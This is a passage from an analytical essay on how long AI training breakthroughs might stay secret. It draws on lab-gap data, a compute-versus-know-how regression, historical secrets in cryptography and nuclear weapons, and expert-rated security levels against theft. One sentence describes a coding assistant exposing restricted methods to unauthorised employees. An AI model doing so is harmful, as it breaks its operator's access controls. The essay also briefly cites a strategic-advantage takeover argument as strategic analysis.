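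A single strong release can mislead for the same reason. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on several well-known benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, so Amodei's estimate may well have been right.

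All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The usable lead depends on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which is longer if the leader has sped up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) estimated both for July 2026. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. But projecting the trends of the two fastest Chinese companies, scaling01 expected them to match Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest announced model, nearly nine months after its April release, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months. This forecast depends heavily on the trend lines, but it shows that the usual way of reporting a gap can make a lead look about half as long as it is.

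Cloutier and colleagues believe that leads are getting shorter. They divide the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer). In each period, they find, open-weight models took about half as long as in the one before to match the closed model that began the period. In the agent period, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. This trend is based on three data points, and each depends on which model and tests the analysts chose. If the agent period starts with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instead, the lead lasted six months, only modestly shorter than the 8.5 months in the reasoning period. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the Chinese lag could widen to as much as nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown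 on distillation.

Much of the lag comes from a shortage of compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI notes that a company that understood a rival's new methods on the day of release would still have to train a new model, which might take three months. That would leave four months of a seven-month lag for everything else, including working out what the rival did. Companies with similar amounts of compute stay closer together. scaling01 finds OpenAI and Anthropic on almost the same path, and together they have released a new model every 51 days on average since late 2025.

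### What is exclusive know-how worth?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of know-how from that of compute. They collected the training compute and scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a model's score from its compute, release period and developer.

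The period term measures improvements that reached the whole field. The developer term measures how much better a company's models do than others trained with the same compute in the same period, which the study calls "secret sauce". The variation that the formula doesn't predict is specific to each model.

The study measures scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones after a correction for guessing. Ten times more compute adds 0.79. This makes it possible to express any other effect as an equivalent amount of compute:

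equivalent compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ 0.79)

Models from the last of the three periods did better by 0.69 than models from the first with the same compute and developer. Shared progress therefore had about the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. Differences between developers were much larger, and some got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Efficiency also varied widely among models by the same developer. After allowing for release period, a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

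At the frontier, all this counted for much less than scale. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% and took about 5,000 times as much compute. By the study's accounting, compute explains 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's, which the authors round to 80–90%. The improvement from one to the other comes to 2.5 in log-odds:

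| Contribution to the improvement | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own know-how | +0.3 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 |

(The parts don't sum exactly to the total because of rounding.) One figure is negative because GPT-4.5 performed worse for its compute than OpenAI's other models. OpenAI's advantage over Meta in know-how was equivalent to only slightly more than a doubling of compute.

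Know-how mattered more for small models. The compute that the major developers needed to reach a score of 15% fell about fiftyfold over the period, and shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributed about equally to the drop. So exclusive know-how was often valuable, but a company also needed the compute to stay at the front. Mertens and colleagues draw the same conclusion for countries.

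The developer term also includes advantages that needn't be secret, such as good data, skilled engineers and access to a stronger model to learn from. The margin of error is nearly as large as the estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies most likely to have valuable secrets. These companies reveal little about their models, so the study used outside guesses of their compute, though leaving those models out didn't change the main result. The 41-fold spread within companies suggests that even a developer with the right recipe can't count on the same efficiency each time, unless much of that spread comes from specialised models or errors in the compute figures.

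The larger problem is that nearly everyone used the same basic method during the period the study covers, which ends in March 2025. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because training compute doesn't include the computation these models do while answering. This removed the biggest change of method in the period. Compute will explain most of the differences between developers when their methods are similar, so the study doesn't show what would happen if one of them had a far better method.

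Under the study's formula, a method a thousand times more efficient, roughly what Byrnes imagines, would add 3 × 0.79, or about 2.4, in log-odds. That is nearly the whole improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. No developer in the data had an advantage close to that size, so the data don't show how long such an advantage would last.

### Has anyone kept a major method for more than a year?

None of these studies documents a developer that kept a lead in efficient general learning secret. The longest delays on record are for GPT-4, which OpenAI released 218 days after its training ended, and Gopher, whose paper DeepMind held back for nine months. Both companies were holding back a finished product, and OpenAI already had the main idea behind Gopher.

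The developer effects that Mertens and colleagues found come closest to being evidence of longer-lasting secrets, because they are averages over two and a half years. Some companies seem to have been more efficient than others throughout that period. A company could achieve that by keeping one important method secret the whole time, or by finding a new one every few months as rivals caught up with the last. The regression estimates a single fixed advantage for each company, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

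Cloutier and colleagues studied advances that rivals later matched, so their statement that "nothing stays secret forever" doesn't account for methods that no rival has found yet. If a company has never used a method in a product, its lead doesn't show up as a gap at all. Companies do use systems that the public hasn't heard of. Anthropic's employees, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

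If a company used a vastly better method in its products, its models would perform much better than their compute could explain. Up to March 2025, no frontier company stood out in this way, although outsiders' estimates of compute are too rough to reveal a modest advantage. It is therefore unlikely that any of these companies was selling models built with a method a thousand times better than everyone else's. A small group that released nothing until its system was finished would not appear in these records, so we cannot tell from them whether such a group has ever existed.

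## How long have comparable secrets lasted outside machine learning?

Older secrets are easier to study than those of AI companies, because archives have opened and some people who kept the secrets have described what they knew and when. In cryptography and nuclear physics, historians can often tell when a discovery was made and when a rival caught up.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Armed forces needed vast numbers of these keys and struggled to manage them, but cryptographers assumed that sharing keys was unavoidable. James Ellis, who worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone. Its unknown author proposed that the recipient of a phone call should add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper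 would hear only noise, although the two speakers shared no secret. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he wondered in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work similarly, and proved within minutes that it could in principle.

Ellis wrote up the proof for his colleagues in January 1970. It showed that a receiver could give everyone a key for locking messages and keep to himself the key for unlocking them, but it gave no practical way of making such a pair. Nobody at GCHQ found one for nearly four years. Then Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had been at the agency for less than six weeks, heard about the problem from his mentor and worked out the basis of a solution overnight. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and gives out only their product, N. The sender writes the message as a number, M, and computes

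C = M^N mod N

which is the remainder after dividing M^N by N. Anyone who knows P and Q can easily recover M from C. Without them it is very hard, provided the primes are large enough. Cocks's paper is dated November 1973. His colleague Malcolm Williamson soon added another scheme, and later a simpler one by which two people could agree on a shared key.

The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman publicly presented the general idea in June 1976. That November they published the same key-agreement scheme as Williamson's. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described RSA, which is nearly identical to Cocks's method. Ellis's idea therefore stayed secret for almost six and a half years, and Cocks's method for a little under three and a half. GCHQ didn't reveal its part until 1997, when the method had been public for 20 years.

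The outsiders also got from the idea to a full method much faster, in 10 months compared with GCHQ's 46. GCHQ couldn't tell how close they were. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history for America's National Security Agency (NSA), Ellis read Diffie and Hellman's first paper and judged in July 1976 that they knew little about how to make the idea work. They managed it a month later. Even after that, an NSA mathematician could only suppose that nobody else had the agency's remaining ideas, since another country might have had them and kept quiet.

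GCHQ gained very little from its years alone with the method. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says that the agency thought seriously about using it but concluded, correctly at the time, that it would cost too much. It would have needed special hardware and would still have been very slow. GCHQ never had a usable lead because building a working system would have taken longer than the method stayed secret.

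A new learning method might well be as short as Cocks's formula, though testing it would take more than pencil and paper. The bigger difference is the number of people looking. Cocks recalls that hardly anyone outside governments took a professional interest in cryptography, and some of his own colleagues thought Ellis's idea was crazy. Thousands of people are now looking for better ways to train AI, so a similar secret would probably not last as long, unless nearly all of them are pursuing the wrong approaches.

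### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM and the NSA kept another cryptographic idea secret for much longer. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages from cash machines. This led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US adopted as a national standard in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds and mixes part of the key into each. A codebreaker who tries to follow one message through the rounds soon loses track of it, because the unknown key affects every step.

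Differential cryptanalysis gets round this by following the difference between two messages. Suppose a and b are matching pieces of the two messages and k is a piece of the key. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings of bits and writing 1 wherever they differ. Then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

and the key has dropped out. As the messages pass through a round, some differences turn into particular other differences more often than chance would predict. A codebreaker who can get enough chosen pairs of messages encrypted can use these patterns to work back to the key.

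Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, writes that he and the rest of IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and designed DES to resist it. IBM published the cipher but, after discussions with the NSA, kept the reasons for its design secret. Publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, which would have reduced America's advantage over other countries in cryptography. Coppersmith doesn't say when the NSA learned the technique, so it may have known before IBM did.

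Some of the ideas became public in 1988, when Bert den Boer broke a simple version of a Japanese cipher. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the technique the same year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and papers by Biham and Shamir followed soon after. The secret lasted about 14 years counting to when Biham and Shamir started work, or 16 counting to publication. They replicated the technique quickly, producing a working attack in about a year.

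The DES case is the best evidence that a small idea can stay secret for a long time. The idea was fairly easy to test, and many cryptanalysts had tried to find shortcuts for breaking DES. They even had clues, because the cipher was public and some of them had worked out several of IBM's design rules by studying it. Coppersmith names ten people who developed DES and mentions several consultants, so a dozen or more people at a company kept the secret. Meanwhile, other designers worked without it. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, say that ciphers developed after DES rested on ad hoc arguments with no theoretical justification.

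IBM, unlike GCHQ, could use its discovery, differential cryptanalysis, straight away. It made DES so resistant to the technique that a differential attack on the full cipher needs more than 10¹⁴ chosen messages, and it did so without revealing what the protection was for. A better learning method might be harder to use so discreetly, since the resulting system would do things that nobody else's could. Rediscovering differential cryptanalysis also would not have made anyone rich, and far fewer people were looking for it than work in the AI industry today.

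### The atomic bomb

Physicists published the first of the discoveries that led to the atomic bomb. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission. The next question was whether each split released enough new neutrons to keep a chain reaction going, which would make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared what Germany would do with the answer and tried to get physicists in other countries to stop publishing.

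In 1939, Leo Szilard nearly persuaded other physicists to keep their research on nuclear chain reactions secret. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how, by early April, Szilard's circle had persuaded Columbia University's physicists to delay their papers, won the support of leading British scientists and brought in the editor of the main American physics journal. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement and feared losing credit and funding to competitors who published. A mistaken news report had also convinced them that the key result was already public in America. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons released by each fission. The paper helped prompt official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

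A second attempt worked better. In June 1940, as France was falling, the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee that could hold them back. Enrico Fermi had already reluctantly agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, so they gave up on carbon and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Keeping even a small secret can therefore matter a lot if the information would have corrected a rival's mistake.

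Still, the central ideas didn't stay in one country for long. In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in England, worked out that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium, not tons. In 1941 the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton independently calculated a figure of 10 kilograms, starting from a paper that Peierls had published after wondering whether he should. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, adds in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that a British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, three months after it was completed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, later passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

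Moscow knew a good deal about that design before the Americans first tested it in July 1945, so the secrecy time for how to build the bomb had already ended. The United States was still the only country with the weapon for just over four years, until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949, and nearly all of that lead was replication time.

Disbelief caused part of the delay. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police, suspected that the spies' reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. As late as May 1945, the project's leaders were asking for only about 400 more people. Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima showed that the weapon worked. A rival may likewise ignore reports of a better learning method, because claims of breakthroughs are common in AI. Keeping the result secret would then protect the lead even after the method has leaked.

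The bigger obstacle was material, because in August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get its uranium. Soviet investigators had found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which by one account saved a year on the first Soviet reactor, but they didn't locate very large deposits until 1946. The Soviets later had to shut down their first plutonium-producing reactor for a year. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were mining, building or otherwise working for the project. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, had originally promised that a bomb would be ready in 1947.

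Estimates of how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union are fairly modest. In Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), Georgy Flyorov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, says they saved one or two years at most. The head of the US Atomic Energy Commission also said one to two years in a 1950 newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Holloway's research, as summarised in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), suggests that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. Perfect secrecy might therefore have extended the American lead from four years to between four and a half and seven.

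Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, cites the Soviet delay as evidence that an AI project could stay well ahead despite spies. The comparison works if the secret is only a small part of what a rival needs. It fails for Byrnes's scenario, in which a rival could finish training within weeks. A method that needed an enormous cluster would be closer to the bomb project, but the leading AI companies already own such clusters, whereas the Soviet Union first had to find uranium ore.

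### Silence as a signal

Keeping quiet can give a secret away. Before the war, Flyorov had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. In 1942 he noticed that recent physics journals from America, Britain and Germany didn't mention fission. He concluded that scientists there must be working on it in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes another Soviet physicist, Igor Golovin, as saying that the lack of any American response to Flyorov's own discovery had helped convince the Soviets that America was building a bomb.

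Flyorov was right, but it isn't clear that his letter changed much. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) reports Golovin's view that the letter may have played some role in reviving Soviet research. Moscow already had the British report by then, and Holloway traces Stalin's September 1942 order to information about German work.

Outsiders can also notice a secret but guess wrongly what it is. When IBM wouldn't explain the design of DES, many people suspected that it was hiding a deliberate weakness that would let the government read messages, but it was actually hiding a strength. In January 1939 Szilard learned of a telegram saying that Joliot's experiments were secret, and he assumed that they concerned fission. Joliot was about to work on fission, but he hadn't begun when the visitor who received the telegram left Paris, and Weart can't tell which experiments it referred to.

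Flyorov could draw his conclusion because physicists across a whole field had been publishing eagerly, then stopped in several countries at once. A small AI group that had never published on efficient learning would leave no such gap. Another secretive project inside a frontier company wouldn't leave one either, since these companies already say little about how they train their models. A well-known researcher who suddenly stopped publishing and hired people for an unnamed project would attract more attention, though observers might still guess wrong about what the project was.

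### Ordinary industry

Most companies have less dramatic secrets and lose them sooner. In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how the product or process worked within about a year. If a company takes two years to develop something, its rivals will therefore probably know what it is working on before it has finished.

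Unlike GCHQ, these firms had motivated rivals, so in that respect they are a better guide to the AI industry. But Mansfield's average covers all kinds of products and processes, including many that matter little and some products that a rival could buy and take apart to see how they work. Fromer (2019), in *Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas*, explains that American trade-secret law allows both this and independent invention. She adds that a company can now run its software on its own machines, so customers never get a copy to examine. A year may therefore be too short an estimate of how long a training method stays secret, since a firm uses the method only internally.

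Firms find it harder to stop staff from sharing what they know. Von Hippel (1988) observes in *The Sources of Innovation* that much engineering know-how never appears in print, so engineers who need it often have good reason to ask people who do similar work at competing firms. A small improvement can spread this way without anyone considering it theft.

Mansfield's figures measure when rivals knew something, which is close to secrecy time, but not how long they took to copy it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a study of citations, found that the most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology, which gives a rough idea of how slowly firms can absorb even published work. These lags are too long to use as replication times because they include the time the second firm took to do and publish its own work. The lags of a few months between AI developers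 suggest that the AI industry moves much faster.

### Would somebody else have the idea?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. They argued that inventions become more or less inevitable once a society has the necessary ingredients. Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961, arguing that many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by several if the others hadn't dropped their work on seeing the result in print. If Merton was right, secrecy removes one of the things that stop rediscovery, because competitors who don't know that somebody has solved a problem won't stop working on it for that reason.

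Critics have since weakened the case for inevitability. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that such lists often group quite different inventions under one name. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed that chance could produce the same pattern. If many people each have a small probability of making a discovery, two or three people will happen to make some discoveries, and no one will make others.

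Simonton's way of thinking can be turned into a rough estimate of secrecy time. Suppose n groups are searching independently, and each has a probability p of finding the idea in any year. The chance that nobody has found it after t years is

(1 − p)^(n × t)

If 30 groups each have a 1% chance per year of finding the secret, it has a 74% chance of surviving one year and a 22% chance of surviving five. With 300 groups, it has a 5% chance of surviving the first year. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on n, the number of groups looking in the right place. Ten thousand researchers who share the same wrong assumption may add almost nothing to n.

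The groups aren't really independent, either, because a new result can make the next step obvious to everyone at once. After the news of fission, groups in Paris and at Columbia both looked for the neutrons it releases, and both had found them by mid-March 1939. Each believed that laboratories everywhere were racing to do the same. According to Weart, only those two were doing that kind of experiment, but that was enough to keep either from having the discovery to itself. Others will probably soon find a discovery in efficient learning if it depends on a recent result that everyone has read, but it could stay secret for years if it depends on an unfashionable theory of the cortex, as Byrnes supposes.

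### The durations, and the secrets nobody has counted

| Secret | Secrecy time | Replication time | Likeness to a small, cheap, widely sought idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | 6 years 5 months | 10 months to a full encryption method | Small and cheap to test, but few people were looking |
| Cocks's encryption method | 3 years 4 months | None to measure, as GCHQ had built no system | The same |
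| Differential cryptanalysis | 14 to 16 years | About 1 year | Small and fairly cheap to test, with a small field looking |
| Design of the plutonium bomb | Over before the first test | 4 years from the start of the crash programme | Widely sought, but enormously expensive to build |
| New industrial products and processes | About 1 year on average | Not measured | Widely sought, but of every size and cost |

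None of the rows closely matches the case of efficient learning, and averaging them would be a mistake. They are also a biased sample. Ellis wrote his history under a rule that he would mention only techniques that were already public, so it leaves out any secrets that outsiders hadn't rediscovered. GCHQ released the story in 1997 because Cocks was about to give a talk on a related subject and expected awkward questions.

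The same doubt applies to DES. According to the textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he hadn't found any stronger attack since, and Coppersmith declined to answer. He may have had nothing to hide, but if he had found such an attack, that secret would belong at the top of the table.

The government agencies weren't ahead on everything, though. Ellis admits that his colleagues hadn't anticipated one family of public-key schemes, which turned out to be weak. Many secrets that leaked within weeks must also be missing from the table, because hardly anyone writes their history. But unlike leaked secrets, those still kept may leave no evidence, so the longest secrecy times on record are probably shorter than the longest achieved.

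## How would the secret get out, and what would it cost to keep?

A rival could get a secret learning method through a leak, through theft or by discovering it independently. Good security makes leaks and theft less likely, but it slows the research of the group keeping the secret, and it can't stop others from discovering the method themselves.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made the first systematic study of how AI developers could protect their methods. They consulted 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts rated how feasible each kind of attack would be for attackers of different strengths, and how well various defences would work. These ratings are informed opinions and were not tested on a real company. The experts included specialists in security engineering, hardware and espionage, but only one in AI research, so their judgements are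 a better guide to how secrets escape than to how soon someone else would discover the same methods independently.

### What makes an idea hard to protect

Four properties largely decide how easily an insight gets out: size, access, medium and observability. Size matters because one person can memorise a short idea, but a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to take. Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. Medium is where the insight is kept, such as in code, in documents, on slides or only in somebody's head. Observability is how much outsiders can work out from the finished product. For example, anyone can see that a reasoning model works through a problem at length, but a subtle change to training may leave no visible trace.

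Someone who knew a method like the one Byrnes imagines could easily take it elsewhere, but outsiders would find it hard to observe until the discoverer released a system built with it. Three colleagues with ten chips could keep the idea to themselves, while a company that wanted to train a large model would have to tell at least some of its engineers.

The same method can also exist in several forms at once. Encryption protects the code but doesn't stop someone from describing the method over lunch, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights could be learned from a glimpse of a screen. They found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a group can't count on its best idea being too large to steal.

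### The trouble with people

The experts worried most about people. They judged several routes feasible even for the weakest attacker in the study, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. These include getting information from former employees, deceiving current ones and exploiting exposed passwords. Such routes depend mainly on the defender's mistakes, so the attacker needs little skill. Researchers also reveal information in conference talks or casual conversation, with no attacker involved. Their profession values openness, so a request for technical detail seems normal.

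The ratings show which attacks an amateur could carry out, but not how often amateurs attempt them. An amateur who couldn't use a stolen training method might still sell it to someone who could.

AI tools have added another way for a secret to leak. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase might show a restricted method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

### Five levels of security

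Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security, each meant to stop an attacker of matching strength. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough means | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Monitoring of important computers |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
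| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal staff | Ten people, several months, $1 million, or one insider | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, watching for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Shielded rooms, isolated networks, rules on travel and publication |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Government-style vetting and no remote work |

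They are less confident about level 5, the highest. They say that a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop its attackers, but only that someone could plausibly claim that a level 5 system would stop most of its attackers.

The main principle behind the levels is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that each group of people knows only what it needs. A company can lock a model's weights on a few servers, but an insight is spread over laptops, messages and memories, so the company has to keep it in fewer places and share it with fewer people. At level 2 this is an informal habit. At level 3 the company keeps lists of who may know what, has people sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment and uses software to enforce the boundaries. At level 4 encryption separates the compartments, so that a spy on the staff could reach only one of them.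 At level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

Compartments work best when a secret has separate parts, because a spy in one compartment might learn only a few of them. If the secret is a single short idea, anyone working on it needs to know most of it, but the group can still tell fewer people.

A rough calculation shows how much that helps. Suppose that k people know the idea, and that each has a probability q of giving it away in any year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that it hasn't leaked after t years is

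(1 − q)^(k × t)

If each person who knows a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, a secret that 10 people know has an 82% chance of lasting the year. If 100 people know it, the chance is 13%. The 2% is invented, and people who work together may not leak independently, but the number of people clearly matters a lot.

### What the highest levels cost

Levels 1 and 2 impose little burden, and most frontier companies may already have reached them. Level 3 resembles what defence contractors do and begins to slow research. Levels 4 and 5 would change the working day of everyone involved and the private lives of some.

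At level 4, researchers can open the most sensitive material only with a second person present or as part of a team. They can't bring their own devices into secure areas or use wireless internet there. They can work remotely only from approved places. Their employer reviews what they publish and post on social media, restricts their trips abroad and requires them to report relationships. It also makes them take holidays and rotate duties, because irregularities often surface when the person who usually does a job is away.

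Level 5 confines all work and conversation about the most protected insights to approved secure sites, where some staff might have to live. The rules allow no exceptions, even when a system breaks down. The hardest rule for AI researchers may be the one that keeps them in a single compartment, because they often need to combine ideas from several areas. A group that can't combine them will take longer to make its method work.

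Strict security therefore helps only if it extends the secret by more time than it adds to the build. The group in the earlier example needs 12 months to build its system and keeps its secret for 18, which leaves a margin of 6 months. If the new rules add a quarter to its build time, building takes 15 months, and the secret has to last more than 21 months for the rules to increase that margin.

The experts disagreed about whether these measures are worthwhile. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for shielded and soundproofed rooms, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states. The disagreement was about how much a given secret was worth, and those who stressed the costs generally didn't deny that the threat was real.

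The time it takes to set up high security may be a bigger obstacle than the daily friction it causes. Secure buildings, vetted staff and trustworthy suppliers can take years to arrange, and some measures may be impossible without a government's help. A group that starts on the day of its discovery could easily lose the secret before these are in place. Rivals might also notice the sudden increase in security and guess the reason, as Flyorov did when physicists stopped publishing. The highest levels of security therefore mainly help a group that had them in place, or nearly so, before the discovery.

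### Did the predicted leaks happen?

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs towards human-level AI to China within 12 to 24 months. He thought thousands of people at these companies had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks, and that some talked freely at parties in San Francisco. He estimated that these secrets could be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more compute.

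He didn't think the leaks were inevitable. He argued that only a few dozen people at a company need to know the details of a given breakthrough. He also pointed to trading firms, which seem to keep their methods secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour. This is encouraging, but he heard it from people in the business, and firms that lost their methods would be less likely to come up as examples. He saw competition between American companies as another obstacle to secrecy. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown for security may fall behind one that doesn't, even if the country would be better off with both of them slower and secure.

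The 24 months ended in 2026, and the public evidence doesn't show whether he was right. The best-known Chinese success of the period is DeepSeek's, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit at least partly to better algorithms. They say DeepSeek trained its models on about a tenth of its American rivals' budget. But DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. None of this is evidence of a stolen breakthrough, though a successful theft might leave no public evidence.

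Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. Chinese models have instead trailed by about seven months on average. Leaks would explain this, but so would Chinese researchers having the same ideas themselves, or learning from American models' answers.

Better security would lengthen a discoverer's lead if leaks are what keep the gap short, but if the cause is rivals rediscovering the idea on their own, a company could isolate its researchers for years and gain almost nothing.

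### Shelf life

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term shelf life for how long an insight gives its owner an advantage. Shelf life can end when somebody else discovers the insight or a better technique supersedes it. Of the two, only rediscovery ends the secrecy time.

Rivals should take a long time to overcome a very large advantage through ordinary progress. Suppose a group has a method a thousand times more efficient than anyone else's and then makes no further improvements. If rivals become four times more efficient each year, which is Amodei's guess for the industry, they will need about five years to catch up. At 20 times a year, MIRI's central estimate for reaching abilities that others already have, they will need a little over two. With an advantage this large, rivals would probably rediscover the method sooner than they would catch up through ordinary progress.

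Security does nothing to prevent independent rediscovery. GCHQ lost its monopoly on public-key cryptography without any known leak. A secret's chance of surviving is roughly the chance that nobody leaks it multiplied by the chance that nobody else finds it. The 10 people in the earlier calculation have an 82% chance of getting through a year without a leak. If 30 outside groups are also searching, as in the earlier rediscovery example, there is a 74% chance that none of them finds the idea that year, so the secret has a 60% chance of surviving the year. Perfect security would raise that only to 74%.

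### Would AI researchers find the idea sooner?

AI systems that do research could greatly raise each group's chance of finding a hidden idea. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was doing more than disproving conjectures.

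On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's internal Claude models. Byrnes had used this problem in June 2025 as an example of an answer that might be simple even though nobody had found it. The proof supports part of his argument, because an answer existed despite all the failed attempts. But it also suggests that such an answer would be hard to keep secret, because the problem had been open since 1859 and was solved only 17 months after Byrnes wrote.

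Searches like this can also be cheap. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computation. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total cost is about $1,000 to $11,000 per result. At those prices a company can look into thousands of questions that its staff would never have time for.

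A new learning algorithm is harder to check than a proof. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, and Epoch AI's *Open Problems* collects unsolved mathematical problems for which a program can test any proposed solution. Nobody has such a program for testing whether an algorithm learns as efficiently as a person. Someone has to train a model with the new method and measure its performance, which takes chips and time. A small trial can also mislead, as it might have done with the Transformer. Mathematicians also have long lists of precisely stated problems to give to an AI, whereas part of the difficulty with learning may be knowing what to ask.

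One of the October results, a new way to compute the Fourier transform, shows how far a mathematical success can be from a useful program. The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n × log n steps for n data points, and the new one has a slightly smaller power of log n. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) doesn't expect anyone to put it to practical use soon, though he expects the ideas in the new papers to lead to some useful things once people understand them. An AI searching for a learning algorithm would need to be rewarded for what works on real chips, and testing that takes longer than checking whether a theorem is true.

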